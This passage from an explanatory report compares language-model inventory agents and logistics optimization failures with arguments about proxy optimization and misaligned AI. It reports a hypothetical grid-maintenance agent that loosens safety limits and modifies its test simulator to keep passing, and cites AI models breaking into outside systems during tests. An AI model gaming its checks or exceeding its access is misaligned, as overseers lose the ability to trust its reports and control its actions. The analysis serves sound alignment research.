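Here θ is the number of weeks of demand the target covers, and λ is the weight the agent's forecast gives to the newest order. The factor 2 appears because each error changes two orders, first up and then down. If θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The table shows the result when each agent's error has a standard deviation of only 2 cases.

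| Position | Standard deviation of orders between games |
|---|---|
| Retailer | At least 2.8 cases |
| Wholesaler | At least 5.4 cases |
| Distributor | At least 9.1 cases |
| Factory | At least 14.9 cases |

All of this variation would occur even if customers bought the same amount every week. The model allows negative orders, and Long and colleagues don't claim that language models follow its rule. It therefore explains the pattern but doesn't predict its size.

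### Why taking a vote did not help

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, with 10 samples and then 100. Orders still differed widely between games, and using the median answer instead gave similar results.

The researchers conclude that the models order badly because they overreact to unfilled orders or neglect goods already on the way, as Sterman's human players did. Asking a model again mostly produces the same faulty reasoning.

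A mistake that appears in every sample would raise costs in all the games, but it would not by itself make the games differ. That also requires randomness, and voting doesn't remove all of it. If a model would order 8 cases in half its samples and 20 in the other half, either order is equally likely to win the vote, however many samples are taken. When 8 wins in one game and 20 in another, the agents in the two games end up with different stocks, and their tendency to overreact widens the gap.

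### Budget limits, shared data and further training

Limiting what agents could spend and training them further each made them much more consistent. The table gives Qwen's results over 30 games of 25 weeks. Variation is the standard deviation of cost as a percentage of average cost.

| | Average cost | Variation | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Budget limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
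| Further training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The budget limit capped spending at twice customers' total demand. It stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing an enormous order, which its supplier would mistake for real demand. Any firm can add such a limit without access to the model's inner workings.

The researchers knew the total demand when they set the limit, but a firm would have to rely on a forecast. If customers wanted three times the forecast, an agent limited to ordering twice the forecast could meet at most two-thirds of demand. A limit that prevents panic ordering in normal conditions could then cause a shortage. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable limit is hard to choose when demand is uncertain.

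Telling every agent what customers were buying reduced costs by between 7 and 38 percent, depending on the model. Giving agents five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 percent, but the more advanced models did worse with this than with the current week's demand alone. Information about stock and goods on order helped little and often made the swings larger.

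The wording of the goal had a large effect on costs. Long and colleagues replaced an instruction to minimize total costs with one to minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which describes much the same objective, and GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 percent. They call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but their own table shows that GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22 percent and Qwen's by 70 percent. A firm that edits an agent's instructions would therefore need to retest the agent, even if the new wording seems to mean the same thing.

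Further training gave the lowest costs. The researchers had Qwen play groups of games with random demand, then trained it to favor decisions that led to lower costs than the group's average. Each order's score included the costs of all the following weeks, because an order's effects take time to appear. One model learned from all four positions, and separate copies of it then played the standard game without communicating.

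When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone, the team did worse than with no training. They take this as evidence that local objectives don't produce coordination. However, the successful version also scored each order by the costs of the agent that placed it. The benefit may have come from combining the experience of all four positions in one model. Each separate model also had less experience to learn from. Independent companies would find a shared model hard to arrange because they would have to pool their operating data.

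### Other tests of language models as inventory managers

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also found the bullwhip effect in language models, and all five models it tested amplified orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the least bias when choosing stock for a single period, yet it produced the largest swings in the Beer Game. So a test of isolated decisions can be a poor guide to how an agent will behave in a supply chain.

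In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) replaced a basic model with a stronger reasoning model at one firm in the chain at a time. Upgrading the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer lowered that agent's own costs but raised the total for the chain. The stronger agent still gave too little weight to goods on order, and it was responding to orders that other agents had already distorted. Upgrading all four agents reduced the swings.

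Sharing data on stock and backlogs also reduced them in every combination of models that Jiang and colleagues tried, but Long and colleagues found that sharing it often made things worse. The two teams used different models and demand patterns, so a firm can't assume that either result applies to its own agents.

Jiang and colleagues report that their agents ordered more steadily than people. Again, the averages exaggerate the difference. The average variance of orders was 39 for basic DeepSeek agents and more than 8,000 for one group of human players, but the medians were 18.7 and 20.5. The agents' main advantage was that they avoided the extreme swings in orders that a few human teams had. A simple rule that follows recent demand did not significantly amplify orders.

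*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with an ordering formula on 1,320 test cases, based partly on sales at the clothing retailer H&M. The score is profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand and having no stock left over. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Who decides | All cases | Steady demand, fixed lead times | Random lead times, lost orders |
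|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.802 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.653 | 0.353 |
| Model, with the formula's advice | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.385 |
| Formula, with the model's forecast | 0.501 | 0.780 | 0.218 |

The formula is a version of the base-stock rule, and it does best in the conditions it was designed for. In the last column, one in four orders was lost and the rest took one, two or three periods to arrive. The formula keeps counting a lost order as stock on its way. If its target is 400 units and an order for 100 is lost, it behaves as if the target were 300, and every further loss lowers the stock again. The language model could infer that an overdue order was lost and replace it.

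This is the best evidence here that agents could help when conditions fall outside the range a formula was built for. Part of the advantage is artificial, because a real buyer would usually learn that a shipment was lost and correct the records.

The model also adjusted its buffer stock too little when shortages became more expensive. As the penalty for a missed sale rose from 1 to 19 times the cost of holding a unit, the share of periods with stock left over rose only from 73.6 to 76.4 percent under the model, compared with 47.0 to 59.7 percent under the formula. A firm that told such an agent that shortages had become very expensive might see little change in its orders.

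Baek and colleagues also ran an experiment with 69 people, using three of the H&M products. People who saw both the formula's and the model's recommendations before placing each order scored 0.534, while the same combination without a person scored 0.482. People improved on the model partly by noticing lost orders the model had missed. When they could only give the model general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464. In this experiment, people added value by checking each order, which is work that automation is supposed to save.

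### What firms had delegated by late 2026

The companies' own evidence shows that they have automated routine ordering on a very large scale, using trained policies such as DeepStock rather than language-model agents. Operators have provided much less evidence about agents that place orders without approval.

The trade press reports growing use of AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (2026) describes agents moving from recommending products to managing inventory and completing purchases. Gross's *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, ‘smart’ shopping* (2026) reports that retailers discussed AI in their supply chains when presenting second-quarter results. But using AI in a supply chain can mean anything from forecasting sales to letting an agent spend money, so such statements don't establish how much authority an agent has.

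*AI Agents E-Commerce Saves Costs at Walmart, General Mills* (Cross, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that an autonomous agent manages inventory across Walmart's American stores. A short article on a trade site is weak support for such a broad claim without Walmart's own account of what the agent decides and when people step in.

Even companies that sell agents describe them as playing a supporting role for now. Wilson (2026) reports in *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work* that the software maker Blue Yonder is replacing dashboards with "supervised" agents. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, write that most supply chains still need people to interpret the software's output and act on it. Metzger is an executive at SAP, which sells business software, so he has a reason to present that as a problem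 to solve, though little reason to understate how many customers already use agents.

Gieger and Metzger also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on supply-chain software with agent features will grow from less than $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030. Firms can buy such software and leave the agents switched off, or require a person to approve every order, so spending will not measure how much they delegate to the agents.

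If many firms let agents act, their decisions may coincide. Gieger and Metzger warn that companies with similar data and optimization methods could all turn to the same suppliers and transport at once. As with Ford's stress test, a company that tested only its own agent would miss this problem.

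## What the cases can show about more powerful AI

The failures in logistics resemble one that some AI researchers expect from far more capable systems. Their argument has four premises:

1. An optimizer pursues a proxy measure instead of the broader result that people want.
2. The measure omits something valuable.
3. Stronger optimization uses up whatever the measure omits.
4. More capable AI systems will optimize more strongly.

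The cases support the claims about proxies and omissions fairly well. The operating ratio leaves out what late trains cost a railroad's customers, and Alibaba's stockout measure treats a shortage of ten units the same as a shortage of a thousand. But many omissions are only partial. For example, the base-stock rule includes a cost for shortages, so ordering software keeps some safety stock.

The cases give mixed evidence on whether stronger optimization depletes things that its measure leaves out. American railroads did cut spare crews to lower their operating ratios. Southwest's aircraft and crew tools produced conflicting plans, but the airline had never built the capacity it lacked, so optimization hadn't removed it. In the Beer Game, poor optimization caused the damage.

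### A model of an incomplete measure

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values. Each attribute has a lower bound, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the person can gain more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. A machine receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

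If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. Otherwise, the machine could still raise the proxy by reducing a missing attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

This outcome isn't necessarily bad, because the missing attributes might matter little. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily bad under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. Formally, the feasible states that reach any given level of value must form a compact set. Second, at least one missing attribute must have a low enough lower bound. Under these conditions, no choice of incomplete proxy avoids the problem.

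A logistics version could have three attributes: savings, speed and spare stock. Suppose a firm can have at most 12 units in total, and s units of any attribute are worth 100 × (1 − 2⁻ˢ), so each extra unit is worth half as much as the one before. The firm starts with plenty of spare stock, and its software counts only savings and speed.

| Savings | Speed | Spare stock | Proxy score | True value |
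|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 150 | 250 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 188 | 281 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 194 | 269 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 197 | 197 |
| 7 | 7 | −2 | 198 | −102 |
| 8 | 8 | −4 | 199 | −1,301 |

At first the software helps by turning surplus stock into savings and speed. True value peaks when the firm has four units of each. After that, the proxy score barely rises while true value falls faster and faster.

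### Stock cannot fall below zero

The last two rows of the table are impossible because a warehouse can't hold negative stock. The firm's true value therefore stops falling at 197, which is 30 percent below the best plan but not catastrophic. Spare crews and spare minutes in a timetable can't fall below zero either. The theorem would be more worrying for an AI system with wider powers, which could affect things that can get much worse than an empty warehouse, such as people's health.

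Neth makes the same objection in general terms in *Against Proxy Optimization*: "The lower bound rescues us." A badly run firm with one unit of each attribute has a true value of 150, so it would gain even if the software removed all its stock. Neth also points out that the compactness condition excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can clearly do harm in those cases too.

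Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. Optimizing the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than when they started. In the table, the well-stocked firm meets this condition but the badly run firm does not. The well-stocked firm starts at 250, and no plan without spare stock is worth more than 197.

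Real just-in-time manufacturers stopped well short of zero stock. Ortiz's estimates suggest their inventory cuts were worthwhile on the whole. Neth's result concerns only where optimization ends up, so it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

A proxy can also be worth using despite the harm, because measuring everything costs money. In the table, using the proxy eventually leaves the firm 84 points of value below the best plan. If finding out what spare stock is worth would cost more than that, the firm does better with the proxy.

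The comparison with logistics also fails where firms lose money from their own shortages. An empty shelf immediately loses sales, so the retailer has a reason to correct the measure it optimizes. The model fits better where the loss falls on someone else, as when a late train closes a customer's factory.

### Measures that name everything but weigh it wrongly

Adding spare stock to the firm's measure would help only if its weight were reasonable, though the weight wouldn't have to be exact. If the software counted stock at one-eighth of its true value, it would choose five units of savings, five of speed and two of stock, and lose only about 4 percent of the best possible value. But if it counted one unit of savings as worth a hundred units of speed or stock, it would put all 12 units into savings, for a true value of about 100.

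Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. For any plan in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some measure that rewards every attribute will lead to that plan, however little people value it. In one of their examples, a restaurant uses an AI agent whose objective rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely.

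In another example, a railroad junction has two switches and so four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent could agree with people about the other three settings and still rank the crash highest. Testing the agent on those three would not reveal the error. Alibaba's tests of its ordering software have a similar gap, because they took place in ordinary months. Cross and colleagues show that such harmful measures exist, but they do not show that training is likely to produce them.

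Companies that copied Toyota's low stock without the rest of its system made a different mistake by treating a means as the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small error of this kind can have severe effects. In its main example, the proxy reward gives an agent M for reaching the goal and M/20 for each period at an intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the whole cycle takes 100 periods, pursuing the goal earns an average of about M/100 per period, so the agent does better by staying at the intermediate step forever.

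### The strong version of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In November 2022 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a stronger version in a post titled *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*. Under this version, if people optimize a measure effectively enough, the thing they wanted it to track will get worse, and may end up worse than if they had done nothing.

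Sohl-Dickstein's post lists 15 activities that people are getting more efficient at, including "reducing slack in supply chains." It suggests that for most of them, the early gains were good for society but getting too good at them could do great harm. It offers no evidence about supply chains in particular.

Sohl-Dickstein's main evidence is overfitting in machine learning. As a program trains on a set of examples, its performance on new cases often improves and then gets worse, even as it keeps improving on the examples. But overfitting doesn't always grow with a program's power. Sohl-Dickstein fitted three models to the same ten data points. A model with four adjustable numbers followed the points roughly. Models with ten and 10,000 both matched the points exactly, but the smaller one made extreme predictions elsewhere, while the larger one was smooth between the points. Sohl-Dickstein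 still calls it a terrible idea to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing misaligned goals.

*Constructing Goodhart*, a post on an online forum, reports that it is surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimizing a nearly correct measure does worse than not optimizing. If the measure is the true goal plus random error, choosing options with higher scores usually improves the result on average. The firm in the table ends up worse off because its software ignores stock completely and the firm had a lot of stock to lose.

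Some evidence from logistics fits the strong version. For example, some of the optimal plans that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested failed badly when the data were very slightly wrong. Just-in-time manufacturing fits it less well, because adopters had higher and steadier sales in ordinary years.

### Kinds of proxy failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its link to the goal, and each has a parallel in logistics.

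| Kind | How it arises | Parallel in logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The option with the best score tends to owe part of it to error | The carrier with the lowest cost estimate turns out to cost as much as the others |
| Extremal | The link holds in the usual range but fails at extremes | Cutting stock does little harm until a supply network passes a threshold |
| Causal | Acting on the measure changes the link | Car makers cancel chip orders on the assumption of normal lead times, then lose their place in the queue |
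| Adversarial | Other people respond to the measure for their own ends | Buyers pad their orders when a supplier rations goods in proportion to orders |

Incentives can cause a related failure that Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a story about people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Investors judged railroads by their operating ratios, which discouraged buffers and gave managers a reason to drop profitable customers with low margins.

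These failures don't all grow in the same way as the optimizer gets stronger. Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it grows slowly. In the carrier example, ten times as many carriers little more than doubled the average disappointment. Causal failures depend on how much the optimizer can change. One small firm's cancelled order barely affects a supplier's lead times, but cancellations across an industry can change them for everyone. A powerful AI system might have effects on that scale by itself.

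In most of the logistics cases, though, an outside shock made conditions extreme. Better ordering software would not have doubled lead times in 2021, although it might have left firms less prepared when they doubled.

### Whether more capable AI would optimize harder

No case tests the premise that more capable AI will optimize more strongly. A test would have to give a weak and a strong optimizer the same measure and compare them in a crisis. For many logistics problems, a stronger solver would make no difference, because once a solver has found the best plan for a linear program, a faster computer can only find it sooner. A more capable AI system would pose a new danger mainly if it could take actions that aren't among a solver's variables.

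*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. The agent is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. An incompetent agent would do little harm because nobody would accept its changes.

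Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about people's wishes a designer would need to build into a fixed measure to make it safe for a highly capable agent. The number of bits is at least

(1/p) × D.

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between the value people require and the value they would get from an agent optimizing an arbitrary goal.

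The result is alarming only if these quantities are extreme. If value runs up to 1, people require 0.5, an arbitrary goal would give about 0.01, and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption only for groups of outcomes with exactly the same value.

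They also prove that limiting an agent's capability can make even a poor measure useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They note that designers can usually fix any single failure once they identify it, and that many AI systems stop learning before deployment, so they don't explicitly optimize a measure while in use.

Sohl-Dickstein has since questioned whether smarter systems pursue one goal consistently. In an informal study, some scientists ranked 60 AI models, organisms, people and organizations by intelligence, and others ranked them by how consistently they pursued a goal. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent. But the raters disagreed widely about consistency, and they may have found the goals of intelligent beings harder to recognize.

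Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested the idea on AI models from 2025 in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026). They gave each model the same questions and coding tasks at least 30 times, then divided its errors into a consistent part and a random part. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share became. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were about as consistent or less so.

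Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Agent bullwhip, in which language models place very different orders in repeated games with identical demand, is more like an industrial accident.

However, they believe none of their tasks had a seriously flawed objective. They worry that where the objective is flawed, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. Most logistics failures involving software are closer to that situation, because a solver with the wrong lead time will recommend the same wrong order every time.

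### How people corrected the systems

An ordering program can choose a quantity, but it can't edit the sales records or prevent staff from overruling it. When Amazon's managers changed which goods had priority in March 2020, their software didn't block the change. Southwest's executives could abandon their recovery plans and cut the schedule by two-thirds. The failures were also obvious, since shelves were empty and passengers were stranded. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes AI models that broke into real outside systems during tests.

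The loss of a buffer is much harder to see than the failure that follows. Neth considers optimizing a proxy until things get worse and then stopping, but warns that the harm may come late and its cause may be unclear. Southwest was running well a month before its collapse, so a manager waiting for results to get worse would have had no reason to act.

The cases also support a more hopeful reading, that institutions notice when they have optimized too narrowly and correct it. Toyota built its chip reserve after the 2011 earthquake. Lufthansa's developers changed their solver's objective to penalize tight schedules.

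Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model offers some support for this reading. If people regularly revise the proxy so that it measures the attributes that matter most at that point, each step can improve true value. In the table, reviewing the proxy when the firm has four units of each attribute would add spare stock to it. Improvement is guaranteed only if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. Neth objects that people who could measure how much every attribute matters would hardly need a proxy.

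Another remedy is to stop the machine from reducing what the proxy omits. In the table, a minimum of four spare units would stop the software at the best plan. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, using several measures, each with a limit on acceptable losses. Neth warns that even a set of measures can miss something nobody knows how to measure.

Many repairs in logistics came only after serious damage. Southwest, for example, had years of warnings but fixed its crew software only after the collapse. The companies could learn from their failures because they survived them and still controlled their systems. A more powerful AI system might act too quickly for a yearly or even weekly review to catch a mistake, and its first serious failure might be much harder to reverse.
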